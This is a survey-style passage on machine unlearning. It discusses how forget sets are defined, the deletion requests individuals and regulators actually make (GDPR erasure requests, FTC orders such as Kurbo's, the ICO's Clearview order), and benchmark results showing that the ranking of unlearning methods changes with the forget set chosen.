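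The data's influence can also persist in abilities that a list of questions doesn't cover. *Position* gives the example of a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and then has to remove it. The edited model might refuse every question in the unauthorised data and still be better at mathematics from having trained on that data. If a model retrained without the data lacks that improvement, the edited model should lack it too.

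Deleting a category also requires deciding what it includes. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussions of their film adaptations. A request to forget how to make bombs could cover only explicit instructions or a lot of ordinary chemistry. *Position* describes these as policy choices that no training set can settle. It proposes reserving "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified forget set, judged against a retrained model or a stated substitute, and using terms such as suppression, editing or refusal for the rest.

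Triantafillou and colleagues propose almost the reverse. They would call the removal of listed examples "untraining" and count the removal of dangerous knowledge as true unlearning. The two papers largely agree that the tasks differ and need separate tests. But if researchers adopted both proposals, "unlearning" would mean removing listed examples in some papers and removing an open-ended category in others.

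The main reply to *Position* is that users and developers care about behaviour. If the danger is that somebody obtains instructions for a weapon, what matters is whether the model provides them, however much its weights differ from those of a hypothetical retrained model. The retrained model could even provide the same instructions, having learned them from another source in its training data. *Position* accepts that preventing disclosure is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs, but objects to presenting it as evidence that the data's influence has gone.

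Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, a survey, go further and argue that retraining is an insufficient standard for models that generate text or images. Such models can express the same information in many ways, and retraining a large one is usually too expensive to provide a reference. Their alternative defines the target by three things: the queries that might elicit the unwanted content, a criterion for recognising it in the output, and the behaviour that should stay the same. The risk that remains after unlearning is

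R(Q) = sup_Π E_{x∼Π} E_{y∼Q(·|x)} [h(x, y)],

where Q is the edited model, x a query, y the model's output, and h a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly the unwanted content is present. Each Π is one way of posing the queries, such as paraphrasing them, and "sup" selects the worst case. The method has to keep this risk below a chosen limit while changing the model's other answers as little as possible, with particular attention to harmless queries close to the target.

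This test is much more demanding than a fixed list of questions, and it partly answers the objection about rephrasing. The boundary is still a matter of policy, because someone has to choose the queries and define h. The test also wouldn't detect the improved mathematics unless the evaluator included it.

Testing neighbouring queries is important because language models may forget more than the listed examples. According to the progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, unlearning the fact that Paris is the capital of France also unlearns that Rome is the capital of Italy about 75% as strongly. This is damage if the request was to remove one fact, but it is the generalisation that category removal requires if the French capital was meant as an example of a wider category. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a welcome case, in which a model that had unlearned how to steal also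 became less able to explain how to make a bomb.

Methods can also generalise too little. Triantafillou and colleagues note that NPO, the restrained version of gradient ascent, can stop a model from producing a particular answer while leaving it able to express the same information in other words. They question whether this is a failure, since nobody has established whether NPO is meant to remove a particular answer or the knowledge behind it.

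For some categories, no one could train the reference model even in principle. A general ability such as detecting edges in images may come from so many different examples that no natural S_full exists, and Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition. Hazardous knowledge can raise a different problem, because researchers often don't know what a large language model was trained on. The texts they use as a forget set may never have been in its training data. If none were, D ∖ S equals D, and perfect untraining would leave the model and its hazardous knowledge unchanged.

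## Which deletion requests people and regulators make

Premise 3 is that the examples in a meaningful forget set have something in common, such as a class, a subclass or a group. Whether real requests fit that description, and whether classes and groups cover most of them, depends on what people and institutions ask to have deleted. Nobody seems to have counted requests to remove data from trained models. The closest evidence comes from erasure requests in general and from regulators' orders that companies delete data or models.

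### Requests from individuals

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives the right to erasure to the person whom the data describes. That person needs one of six grounds, such as that the organisation no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent, or that the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The organisation can refuse if one of five exceptions applies, such as freedom of expression or a legal duty to keep the records. The ground closest to describing a group covers data that an online service collected from a child, but each child still holds the right separately.

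*Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board, examines how organisations handle these requests. It draws on answers that 32 data protection authorities gathered from 764 organisations. Most had received no erasure request in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Customers were the most willing to ask, while job applicants, employees, contractors and users of public services asked less often. Seven authorities noticed that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians made more than their share of requests.

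The survey's percentages count organisations rather than requests, so they are a poor guide to the typical request. More than half of the respondents were public bodies, and larger organisations generally receive more requests. A company with 5,000 requests a year would receive more than 500 organisations with nine each combined, but would count as one respondent. The figures also cover all kinds of personal data and don't separate out requests about trained models.

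The EDPB describes some cases that reached the authorities, though it does not sort the requests by what people wanted erased. A Maltese insurer had to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy. In Finland, a person won the removal of personal data from an internet forum because they had been underage when the messages appeared. The Hungarian authority ordered an organisation to erase a video of an altercation. If a model had been trained on this material, the forget set would be one person's records in the Maltese case and perhaps a single item in the Hungarian one.

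Even a request from one person can be ambiguous. Some organisations ask which data the request covers, and some treat closing an online account as erasure, although they keep other data about the customer. The confusion expected in Premise 2 does occur, but an organisation can clear it up by asking.

### Orders that cover a group

Regulators sometimes order deletions that no individual requested. In March 2022 a US court approved the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) settlement with WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo. According to the FTC, the companies had marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without their parents' permission. The settlement required them to pay $1.5 million, delete the data they had illegally collected from children under 13, and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

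According to FTC guidance for other businesses, the companies had previously deleted a child's data only when a parent asked. The order covered all the other children too, and gave the companies 30 days to delete the data unless they notified the parents and obtained their consent. In the notation for group-wise forgetting, the function g would have to depend on both whether the child in each record was under 13 and whether a parent had agreed.

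A benchmark would treat both age and parental consent as known, but here the recorded ages were unreliable. Hundreds of users had signed up as over 13 and later changed their birth dates to show they were younger. Others may have lied about their age and never corrected it, in which case their records would stay in the retain set. Whether a parent consented also doesn't indicate what a child ate or weighed. If many parents had consented, a model could learn from their children's records most of what it had learned from the records of children without consent. Deleting the records without consent would then be more like deleting a random sample of children's records than like deleting every rocket image from CIFAR-20.

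Other orders have similar scopes. In 2023 the FTC required Edmodo, an education platform, to delete models or algorithms developed with children's data for which it had neither a parent's consent nor a school's authorisation. The 2021 settlement with the photo storage app Everalbum covered users of all ages. It required the company to delete the data, models and algorithms that it had developed from users' photos and videos without their express consent, according to *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

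A deletion order can also cover a group defined by where people live. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview AI, a US company, more than £7.5 million for collecting images of UK residents from the web and adding them to a face recognition database. It also ordered the company to delete the data it had obtained from UK residents, as Out-Law News reports. To comply, Clearview would need to know where the people in its photographs live, which it can't tell from their faces.

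A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the ICO lacked jurisdiction to issue the Clearview order, and a higher tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025. An update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) states that Clearview received permission in December 2025 to take the case to the Court of Appeal.

These cases show that deletions covering a group are realistic. The groups depend on age, consent, residence or the origin of the data, and none of the orders requires a company to make a model forget one of its labels. The cases therefore support group-wise forgetting much more than class-wise forgetting. The cases are few, but a single order can affect far more people than thousands of individual requests. Whether groups account for "most" deletions depends on whether one counts requests or records, and the sources don't provide a total for either.

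### Destroying models instead of editing them

The Kurbo order covers "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from the children's data. Read literally, this would include a model edited by approximate unlearning, because the method starts from the original model and the result is still developed partly from that data, however closely its behaviour matches a retrained model's. A new model trained from scratch on other data would fall outside the definition. A company under such an order would gain little from an unlearning method unless the regulator agreed to accept it.

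In the Kurbo case, there may have been no model to destroy. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the FTC had not alleged that the companies trained algorithms on the children's data, and that nobody had identified any affected model. The Everalbum complaint, by contrast, was about training face recognition on customers' photographs. The Kurbo settlement was the first to apply this remedy under the US children's privacy law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. It is good evidence of how regulators may define a deletion, but it does little to show that a company needed to remove a group from a working model.

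The FTC may now be moving away from deletion remedies. On March 30, 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people see the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) also reports his view that all options remain open but a remedy has to solve the problem. That day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and Match Group Americas that required no deletion. An earlier $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy also required none.

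A deletion followed the OkCupid settlement anyway. In 2014, OkCupid had given about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without the users' knowledge. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and confirmed that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The photos' source defines the group exactly, as in a group-wise test, but Clarifai didn't need to unlearn anything because it deleted the models.

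### Forgetting a person while the task stays the same

Class-wise forgetting changes the model's task, but most people who ask to be forgotten want the system to keep working. Choi and Na (2023) criticise it on this basis in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks*, saying that forgetting a digit from MNIST makes little sense to a human being. Somebody might reasonably want a digit recogniser to forget their handwriting, but that would include several digits.

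Choi and Na call their alternative "task-agnostic" unlearning. The model predicts an attribute such as a person's age, but the deletion request concerns the person's identity. To test this, they built two benchmarks in which every photograph has both a task label and an identity number.

MUFAC contains just over 13,000 face photographs collected from participants in South Korea. The model sorts them into eight age ranges, starting with birth to six years. MUCAC contains 30,000 photographs from CelebA, and the model classifies each as male or female, old or young, and smiling or not. In both benchmarks, the forget set consists of all the training photographs of selected people.

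No person appears in more than one of the forget, retain, test and "unseen" sets. The last of these provides a comparison for a membership attack, which tries to distinguish the forgotten people from people the model never trained on by looking at the model's error on each photograph. If M is the attack's accuracy, the forgetting score is M − 0.5, with zero as the ideal. Choi and Na combine it with test accuracy, Acc, in a single score:

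NoMUS = λ · Acc + (1 − λ) · (1 − 2|M − 0.5|).

The weight λ is ½ in the experiments, and the best possible score is 1. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on MUFAC. CF-3 fine-tunes only the last three layers. Advanced NegGrad, like NegGrad+, combines gradient ascent with fine-tuning. UNSIR has a row for each of its two stages.

| Model | Test accuracy (%) | Forgetting score | NoMUS |
|---|---|---|---|
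| Original | 59.51 | 0.2136 | 0.5839 |
| Retrained | 48.80 | 0.0445 | 0.6994 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.55 | 0.2129 | 0.5898 |
| CF-3 | 59.00 | 0.2126 | 0.5823 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.48 | 0.0485 | 0.6538 |
| UNSIR, after damage | 58.93 | 0.2089 | 0.5857 |
| UNSIR, after repair | 59.25 | 0.1990 | 0.5972 |
| SCRUB | 59.84 | 0.1415 | 0.6576 |
| Advanced NegGrad | 56.33 | 0.0953 | 0.6863 |

UNSIR, which was designed to remove classes, made the forgotten people only slightly harder to detect. The attack was right 69.9% of the time after UNSIR was applied, compared with 71.4% for the original model and 54.5% for the retrained one. This supports Choi and Na's warning that methods that succeed at removing classes may not succeed at removing people. Advanced NegGrad came closest to the retrained model's overall score, with an attack accuracy of 59.5%.

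The forget sets in these benchmarks are more realistic than their score, NoMUS. NoMUS is highest when test accuracy is high and attack accuracy is exactly 50%, but the retrained model meets neither condition. On MUCAC, the retrained model scores 0.8631, while the original model scores 0.8858 before any unlearning. SCRUB scores highest, at 0.9058. Gradient ascent scores 0.6740 even though its average accuracy on the three yes-or-no questions is 41.93%, which is below chance. Reporting each measure's distance from the retrained model would avoid these results.

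*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same kind of request and considers a practical difficulty that most benchmarks ignore. The person's original photographs may no longer be available when the request arrives, and a company that has already deleted the files can't use them to edit the model.

The method stores a summary of each person's features in a memory outside the main network, which the model uses when making predictions. When someone asks to be forgotten, the method deletes that person's summary and then briefly trains the model on retained data and one new photograph of the person. This was up to 54.8 times faster than retraining, not counting the time spent preparing the summaries.

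Fan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the summary doesn't prove that the network's weights have lost the information. The summaries are themselves sensitive data, and a company has to set up the memory before it receives any deletion requests. Like the MUFAC test, the method requires a record of who appears in each photograph, which a company would otherwise have no reason to keep for an age classifier.

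### One person as a class and as a group

A defender of the coverage claim can reply that it always included identity forgetting. Suppose a company has 10,000 photographs of 500 people, 20 of each. If it trains a face recogniser with one label per person, a request from one person removes a whole class, and the target for forget accuracy is zero. If it trains an age classifier on the same photographs, the same request removes a small group from labels that hundreds of other people share. The retrained model may then estimate that person's age about as accurately as it estimates a stranger's.

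The reply is correct but incomplete. One person's photographs qualify as a group under the earlier definition because they share a real property that existed before anyone made a request. They also differ from a random sample. A random tenth of the company's collection would contain about two of any given person's 20 pictures and leave the other 18 in the retain set. The chance that it contained all 20 is roughly 1 in 10^20. A standard random test therefore provides little information about removing a person with many photographs, because the ones that remain can help the model with the ones it is supposed to forget.

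If a "group" can have a single member, such as the Hungarian video, then any training example counts as a group, and the coverage claim becomes nearly true but much less informative. A claim about which benchmarks to use needs a narrower definition, because results for forgetting rockets or the sea don't show how well a method will forget one person in an age classifier.

The wider meaning also undermines the reason for preferring groups. Seo and colleagues wanted forget sets with a common feature because they expected a random sample to contain nothing worth removing. But when Di and colleagues removed 82 people's photographs from a smile classifier's training data, the retrained model did about as well on those photographs as on the test set, which is also what would happen with a random forget set. Each person's photographs had only a face in common, and with respect to smiling the 82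 people were close to a random sample.

### Who asks, and when

Treating the people who request deletion as a random sample would be a simplification, since people don't decide at random whether to ask. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, expect requests to depend on what people want, whom they know and what their data contains.

An adaptive requester can react to earlier updates of the model. In one example, Alice tries a new language model and sees no reason to complain. After other people's deletions have changed the model, it starts to reproduce her personal information, and she asks the company to remove that information. Bob has to decide whether to request deletion before the company processes all requests in one batch and publishes the final weights. He also sees no problem beforehand, but the published model reproduces his information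 and he can do nothing about it. This outcome is plausible because Carlini and colleagues found that after they removed the examples most exposed to membership attacks, other examples became more exposed.

The second property is whether people act individually or collectively. The members of an authors' guild can vote to withdraw all their novels from a model's training data, a request that fits group-wise forgetting well. The participants in a medical study may not know one another's names, so each decides based on their own data and what the model reveals. If several of them withdraw, their records may have nothing in common except that these people asked for deletion.

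Cianfarani and Cohen then ask how much each kind of requester could lower a model's accuracy by choosing the most damaging deletions. They begin with a model that answers correctly for any subpopulation with at least one example in the training data and otherwise guesses between two labels. A deletion therefore affects the model only when it removes the last example of a subpopulation.

Suppose there are two equally common subpopulations and the training set has about N examples, so each subpopulation has roughly N/2, with some chance variation. The requesters may delete N/2 examples, so each subpopulation has about an even chance of being small enough to remove completely. Collective requesters know which is smaller, so they fail only if both are too large and succeed with probability 1 − ½ · ½ = ¾. Individual requesters have to guess, so they succeed with probability ½. In either case,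 success raises the model's error from zero to ¼. The expected damage is 3/16 for collective requesters and 1/8 for individual ones, a ratio of 1.5.

Adaptivity mattered less in this setting. A computer search found an example in which it let individual requesters do about 6% more damage. The best collective requester gains nothing from adaptivity when the company retrains after deletions, because that requester already knows the whole dataset and the final model depends only on the data that remains. Both 1.5 and 6% are lower limits, so larger advantages may exist.

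The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10. Each simulated requester deleted 9,000 images (36%) in batches of 1,000. With retraining, test accuracy was 83.2% after random deletions. It was 81.6% when the requester started with the images that had the highest estimated Shapley values, which measure how much an image adds to test accuracy on average when it is added to different subsets of the data. It fell to 62.7% when the requester recalculated these values as images were deleted.

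This large effect of adaptivity doesn't contradict the theory, which concerns the best possible requester. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that choosing images once by their original Shapley values is not the best strategy, and recalculating the values evidently improves it a lot. The experiment is weaker evidence that requesters do more damage by acting collectively. An individual version of the Shapley requester did even less damage than random deletion, but probably because its estimates were too noisy.

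Two of the simulated requesters have motives closer to ordinary people's. One deletes the images that the model classifies most confidently and correctly, like a person who doesn't want a model to classify them correctly. The other starts with the images most exposed to a membership attack. In both cases, the model's test accuracy ended below 84%, near the result for random deletion. When the company retrained the model, making the requesters adaptive hardly changed this. For these motives and this dataset, a random forget set was a fair guide to the effect on overall accuracy, though it would still be a poor guide to each person's exposure.

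The effect of deletions on accuracy also depends on the unlearning method. With SCRUB, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all, even after 9,000 deletions, and the adaptive requester had a much smaller effect. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that some approximate methods may be more resistant to such requests. But if retraining on the remaining images gives a much less accurate model, a method that avoids the loss has failed to match the retrained model, which is the reference.

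These results come from simulations with one type of network and one dataset, and include no data on real requesters, few of whom would set out to make a model worse. They still show that forget sets of equal size can lower accuracy by very different amounts, even when none of them is a class or a labelled group. The order of requests can also matter, and a test that deletes everything at once can't measure its effect. Gupta and colleagues had earlier shown that splitting the data among smaller models no longer guarantees unlearning when people can react to previous updates.

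The following table matches the kinds of request in this section, and two from earlier ones, with the tests that represent them best.

| Request | Example | Closest test | What the usual version leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, in a model that names people | A user of a face recogniser | Class-wise forgetting | Little, if the class contains all of that person's data |
| One person, in a model with another task | A face in an age classifier | Identity forgetting, a kind of group-wise forgetting | Missing originals and missing identity records |
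| One item | A single video or forum message | Random forgetting, with results for each record | Exposed records that an average hides |
| Many unrelated people over time | Customers of an online service | Random forgetting of people, with all the records of each | The order of requests and reactions to earlier updates |
| Members who decide together | An authors' guild | Group-wise forgetting by author | Deliberate choice of influential data |
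| Children without parental consent | Kurbo and Edmodo | Group-wise forgetting by age and consent | False birth dates; orders to destroy the model |
| Residents of one country | Clearview | Group-wise forgetting by residence | Unknown residence |
| All data from one source | OkCupid photos at Clarifai | Group-wise forgetting by source | The option of deleting the model |
| Data that an attacker altered | Images with a planted trigger | Group-wise forgetting with an incomplete list | Altered images that nobody has found |
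| A whole category of objects | Airplanes in CIFAR-10 | Class-wise forgetting | A known person or regulator who wants it |

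## How results change with the forget set

Several studies keep the model and dataset fixed and change only the forget set. In most of them, the ranking of methods changes, sometimes drastically. A test whose forget set differs from the requests it is meant to represent may therefore not show which method would handle those requests best. Each forget set has its own retrained model as the target, so a change in a method's score may come from the method's behaviour, the new target, or both.

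### Early evidence

In 2024, *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* compared forget sets of 3,000 images with low, middling and high memorisation scores. It used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, and scored methods by

ToW = (1 − Δ_f)(1 − Δ_r)(1 − Δ_t),

where each Δ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget, retain or test set. ToW stands for "tug-of-war", and a perfect match scores 1.

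Most methods did worse as memorisation increased. Random relabelling and SalUn improved, because they force forget accuracy down whether or not retraining would lower it. On CIFAR-10, SalUn worked best on the most memorised images and fine-tuning worked best on the middle set. For the least memorised images, leaving the model unchanged was among the best options. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ worked best on all three sets.

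The researchers then combined 1,000 images of each kind into one forget set and unlearned them in three stages, using a suitable method for each. On CIFAR-10 this scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best method applied to the whole set at once. Splitting the set into three random parts lowered the score of all four methods they tried, so the gain came from sorting the images, not from working in stages.

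The paper's second factor is entanglement, the degree to which the forget and retain sets mix in the model's internal features. Its entanglement score is

ES = (V_r + V_f) / ½(‖μ_r − μ‖² + ‖μ_f − μ‖²).

Here μ_r, μ_f and μ are the average features of the retain set, the forget set and all the training data. V_r and V_f are the average squared distances of the retain and forget sets' features from μ_r and μ_f, respectively. The score is high when both sets are widely spread around nearly the same centre. The researchers built three forget sets for CIFAR-10 with scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one, and the relabelling methods did especially badly.

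The formula also gives rough scores for the standard tests. If the ten classes of CIFAR-10 formed tight, equally spaced clusters, one whole class would score about 2. For a random sample of n images, the averages differ only by chance, and the score is roughly 4n, or more than 12,000 for 3,000 images. Random forgetting is therefore much more entangled than any of the three constructed sets, and class-wise forgetting is much less entangled. Because the score for a random sample grows with its size, it is safest to compare only forget sets of the same size.

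### Worst-case forget sets

*Challenging Forgets*, also from 2024, searches for the forget set on which unlearning has the least effect. The search alternates between unlearning the current candidate set and changing the candidates to minimize the unlearned model's error on them. Maximizing that error instead finds what the paper calls the easiest case.

The following table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data in each forget set. Each figure is the distance from the retrained model in percentage points, averaged over forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and membership inference. CF-k fine-tunes only the last few layers. Boundary shrinking relabels each forget image as the nearest wrong class.

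| Method | Random | "Worst case" | "Easiest case" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.00 | 1.37 | 9.10 |
| CF-k | 4.36 | 0.08 | 27.24 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 2.31 | 1.72 | 10.48 |
| SCRUB | 9.91 | 0.82 | – |
| Random relabelling | 4.38 | 24.88 | 11.40 |
| SalUn | 1.89 | 24.51 | 11.94 |
| Boundary shrinking | 6.84 | 37.22 | 16.94 |

SalUn ranked first of nine methods on the random forget set but sixth on the worst-case set. The attack classified 96% of the worst-case images as unseen when applied to SalUn's model, but none when applied to the retrained model. CF-k rose from sixth on the random set to first on the worst-case set.

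The names "worst" and "easiest" are confusing because they describe how hard it is to make the model fail on the forget set, not how hard it is to match the retrained model. The retrained model labels every worst-case image correctly, so a method that barely changes the original model nearly matches the retrained one. The retrained model mislabels 43% of the easiest-case images, and all the methods with results for both sets, except the relabelling ones, were farther from matching it on the easiest set. This agrees with the finding that memorised images are hard to unlearn.

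The paper also selected hard classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It removed 90% of the images in each of 100 classes, leaving the rest so that the model would keep an output for every class. The retrained ResNet-18 mislabelled 72.92% of the removed images when the classes were chosen at random, but 45.92% when they were the hard ones. The hard classes were mostly animals and insects that the model classified with high confidence.

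After random relabelling, the model misclassified 99.89% of the removed images from the hard classes, and its retain accuracy was 39.70%, compared with 66.64% for the retrained model. Fine-tuning stayed within ten points of the retrained model on every measure. The forget-accuracy targets for hard and easy classes both depend on the tenth of the images that was not removed. Removing those too would have made the target zero for any choice of classes, so forget accuracy could not have distinguished hard classes from easy ones.

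### Six scenarios with one model

In *MUBox*, Li and colleagues made a broader comparison of 23 methods, including retraining. They used the same ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with five ways of choosing the forget set and a sixth scenario for poisoned data. The whole-class forget set is the airplane class (5,000 images), and the other four forget sets in the table have 1,000 images each. "Loss" is the original model's error on an image. The first row gives the retrained model's forget accuracy in per cent, and the other rows show how far above or below it each model's forget accuracy is. Projected-gradient unlearning (PGU) avoids changing the weights in directions that matter for the retained data.

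| Model | Part of one class | Random, all classes | Whole class | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (accuracy) | 93.40 | 90.10 | 0.00 | 93.10 | 67.30 |
| Original | +6.60 | +9.90 | +100.00 | +6.90 | +32.70 |
| PGU | −1.60 | +4.60 | +85.14 | +6.90 | +25.80 |
| SCRUB | +6.60 | +9.90 | 0.00 | +6.90 | +31.90 |
| ℓ1-sparse | +6.60 | +9.90 | +97.00 | +6.90 | +30.20 |
| SalUn | +6.60 | +8.50 | +3.48 | +6.90 | +8.60 |
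| SSD | −93.40 | −38.10 | 0.00 | −26.90 | −26.70 |

The ranking of methods depends heavily on the forget set. PGU came closest to the retrained model when the forget set was part of a class, but it failed to remove most of the class when the forget set was the whole class. SCRUB removed the whole class perfectly but, by this measure, had no effect in three of the other four scenarios.

The columns are easier to compare by the share of the distance between the original and retrained models that a method covers. PGU covers 76% for part of a class, 54% for the random set and 15% for the whole class, while SalUn covers 0%, 14% and 97%. Although a gap of +6.60 is much smaller than one of +85.14, a method can achieve it by leaving the model unchanged.

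SSD fails in the opposite way. When it removed all the airplanes, the model's test accuracy was 83.81%, close to the retrained model's 84.15%. When it removed 1,000 random images, test accuracy was 50.14%, compared with 92.93% after retraining, even though this request covered a fifth as many images and required much less change.

Li and colleagues conclude that every method fails on the lowest-loss images, and they name SSD as one of the two best compromises. Their choice of SSD seems to favour low forget accuracy. The original model's accuracy on these images was less than seven points above the retrained model's, so for most of them there was little to remove, yet SSD ended almost 27 points below the retrained model.

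Low loss was also a poor way to find images that need no unlearning. The retrained model mislabelled almost 7% of the low-loss images, but none of the images that *Challenging Forgets* found by its search. The original model had 100% accuracy on its training data, so its loss may be a weak indicator of which images it could have labelled without training on them. The figures for the highest-loss images are less certain, because one membership result in *MUBox* implies that the retrained model labelled only 38.2% of them correctly, not 67.3%.

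The choice of forget set also affects the measures. When the forget set was part of one class, two of the five membership attacks classified all its images as unseen even for the original model, which had trained on them. When the forget set was random images from all classes, the same two attacks classified only 12% and 0.1% of them as unseen for the original model.

In the sixth scenario, the results depended on how the data was poisoned. FCS and NIU, two entries from the public unlearning competition, were among the most effective methods when Li and colleagues had swapped labels between pairs of classes. Both did badly against a backdoor trigger, which most other methods removed; FCS left an attack success rate of 35%. Knowing only that the forget set is poisoned is therefore not enough to predict which method will work.

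Li and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper in every scenario, so their results show how published methods perform on new kinds of requests without adjustment. Some of the failures might disappear with better settings.

### Forgetting classes that resemble one another

Class-wise tests also differ in which classes they remove. If 100 random ImageNet classes are removed, classes similar to many of them remain, so a model retrained without the 100 can still learn similar features. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) argues that this makes random classes a weak test of whether a method has changed the model's internal features. The paper compares removing random classes with removing 100 to 300 classes chosen for their resemblance to a "downstream task", another classification problem for which someone might reuse those features.

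They used three such tasks, including one with photographs of 200 bird species and another with pictures of household and office objects. They averaged the original model's features over the images in each ImageNet class and each downstream class. They then removed the ImageNet classes whose averages were most similar to those of the downstream classes.

Two measures compare the features of the unlearned and retrained models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is high when the two models agree about which images resemble one another. The other is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each downstream image by a vote among the five images with the most similar features. Kim and colleagues combine them as

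AGR = (1 − G) · CKA,

where G is the difference in nearest-neighbour accuracy between the two models. A second score, AGL, multiplies four terms of the form "1 minus the accuracy gap", for the training and test images of the forgotten and retained classes. The harmonic mean of AGR and AGL gives an overall score. In each case, 1 is ideal.

The choice of classes strongly affected the target. On the bird photographs, the nearest-neighbour classifier was 43.4% accurate with the original ResNet-50's features. Retraining without 100 random classes lowered this by 6.5 points, to 36.9%. Retraining without the 100 most bird-like classes lowered it three times as much, by 19.5 points, to 23.9%.

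The table shows forget accuracy followed by retain accuracy, both in per cent, for the removal of 100 classes. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forgotten image its most probable label among the retained classes. DUCK moves the features of each forgotten image towards the centre of the nearest wrong class. Contrastive unlearning pushes the features of forgotten and retained images apart.

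| Method | Random classes | Similar to household objects | Similar to birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 / 76.0 | 0.0 / 76.2 | 0.0 / 74.9 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 / 79.5 | 1.1 / 80.0 | 0.7 / 78.6 |
| DUCK | 0.9 / 74.6 | 1.5 / 73.9 | 6.8 / 74.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9 / 79.5 | 7.1 / 80.1 | 24.4 / 78.5 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 2.1 / 73.9 | 1.3 / 59.8 | 0.5 / 43.4 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 / 67.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 3.5 |
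| Random relabelling | 6.3 / 14.3 | 0.3 / 4.5 | 9.6 / 40.2 |

Pseudo-labelling and DUCK were the two best methods in all three columns, but the order of the other methods changed. SCRUB was usable on random classes but destroyed the model on similar ones. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because SCRUB puts no limit on the reward the student gets for moving away from the teacher on the forget set.

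Part of the change may come from the settings, though, because Kim and colleagues tuned the methods on random classes and reused those settings for similar ones. When they removed 200 bird-like classes using the settings for 200 random classes, contrastive unlearning kept a retain accuracy of 75.5%, almost exactly that of the retrained model. If similarity alone had caused its fall to 43.4%, removing more classes should not have restored its accuracy. SCRUB's retain accuracy still fell to 3.9%.

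After fine-tuning, the model retained much more knowledge of the bird-like classes than of the random ones. This is probably because fine-tuning removes a class only indirectly, when training on the retained images overwrites what the model learned about it. ImageNet has about 60 kinds of bird, so removing the 100 most bird-like classes leaves few similar images to train on, and little in that training conflicts with what the model knows about birds.

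The same reasoning fits the results for random relabelling, which damaged retained classes less when the forget set was bird-like than when it was random, and most when it was household objects. ImageNet has hundreds of classes of man-made objects, so removing 100 of them still leaves many that look similar. This reading is tentative because the settings may have suited some forget sets better than others.

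The representation scores also need a baseline. For random classes, DUCK had the highest AGR, 0.85, followed by pseudo-labelling at 0.84. Kim and colleagues give no AGR for the original model, but their figures for its features imply about 0.81. DUCK's features were therefore only slightly closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were. SCRUB scored 0.60, well below the original model. Methods are easier to tell apart when the forget set contains bird-like classes, because the original and retrained models differ more.

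### Examples, sub-intents and classes in text

All these comparisons use images. Wu and Lim (2026), in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, tested language models that choose the purpose, or "intent", of a customer's message from a list of options. Their main dataset, BANKING77, has 77 intents, such as asking when a transfer will arrive. They compared three deletions:

- Example deletion removes a random 5% of the training messages.
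- Association deletion removes ten clusters of related messages, each a "sub-intent" within a larger intent whose other messages remain. It is a form of subclass forgetting.
- Class deletion removes every message belonging to four intents, which stay on the list of options.

For each deletion, Wu and Lim first measured how much retraining without the data changes a model. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to all the options. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The table gives the median over 20 models.

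| Deletion | Deleted messages | New messages related to them |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Sub-intents | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Whole classes | 0.477 | 0.396 |

The order was the same for all 20 models. Wu and Lim also trained several copies of the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on the same data with different random seeds. The effect of deleting random examples was at most about twice the difference between those copies, so they did not test unlearning methods on it. They note that this doesn't prove the model had memorised nothing.

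For the other two deletions they define a method's progress as

P = 1 − d(unlearned, retrained) / d(original, retrained),

where d is the average divergence. Doing nothing gives 0, matching the retrained model gives 1, and moving away from it gives a negative number. This is the share of the distance covered, calculated from full probabilities instead of accuracy.

SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, was the best method for deleting classes with Qwen3.5-0.8B. In one run it reduced the divergence from 0.608 by 0.359, or 59%. For sub-intents, its average reduction was only 0.019, which is small even compared with the typical shift there of about 0.15. Wu and Lim compared several methods only on whole classes, so the experiment cannot show whether another method would have done better on sub-intents.

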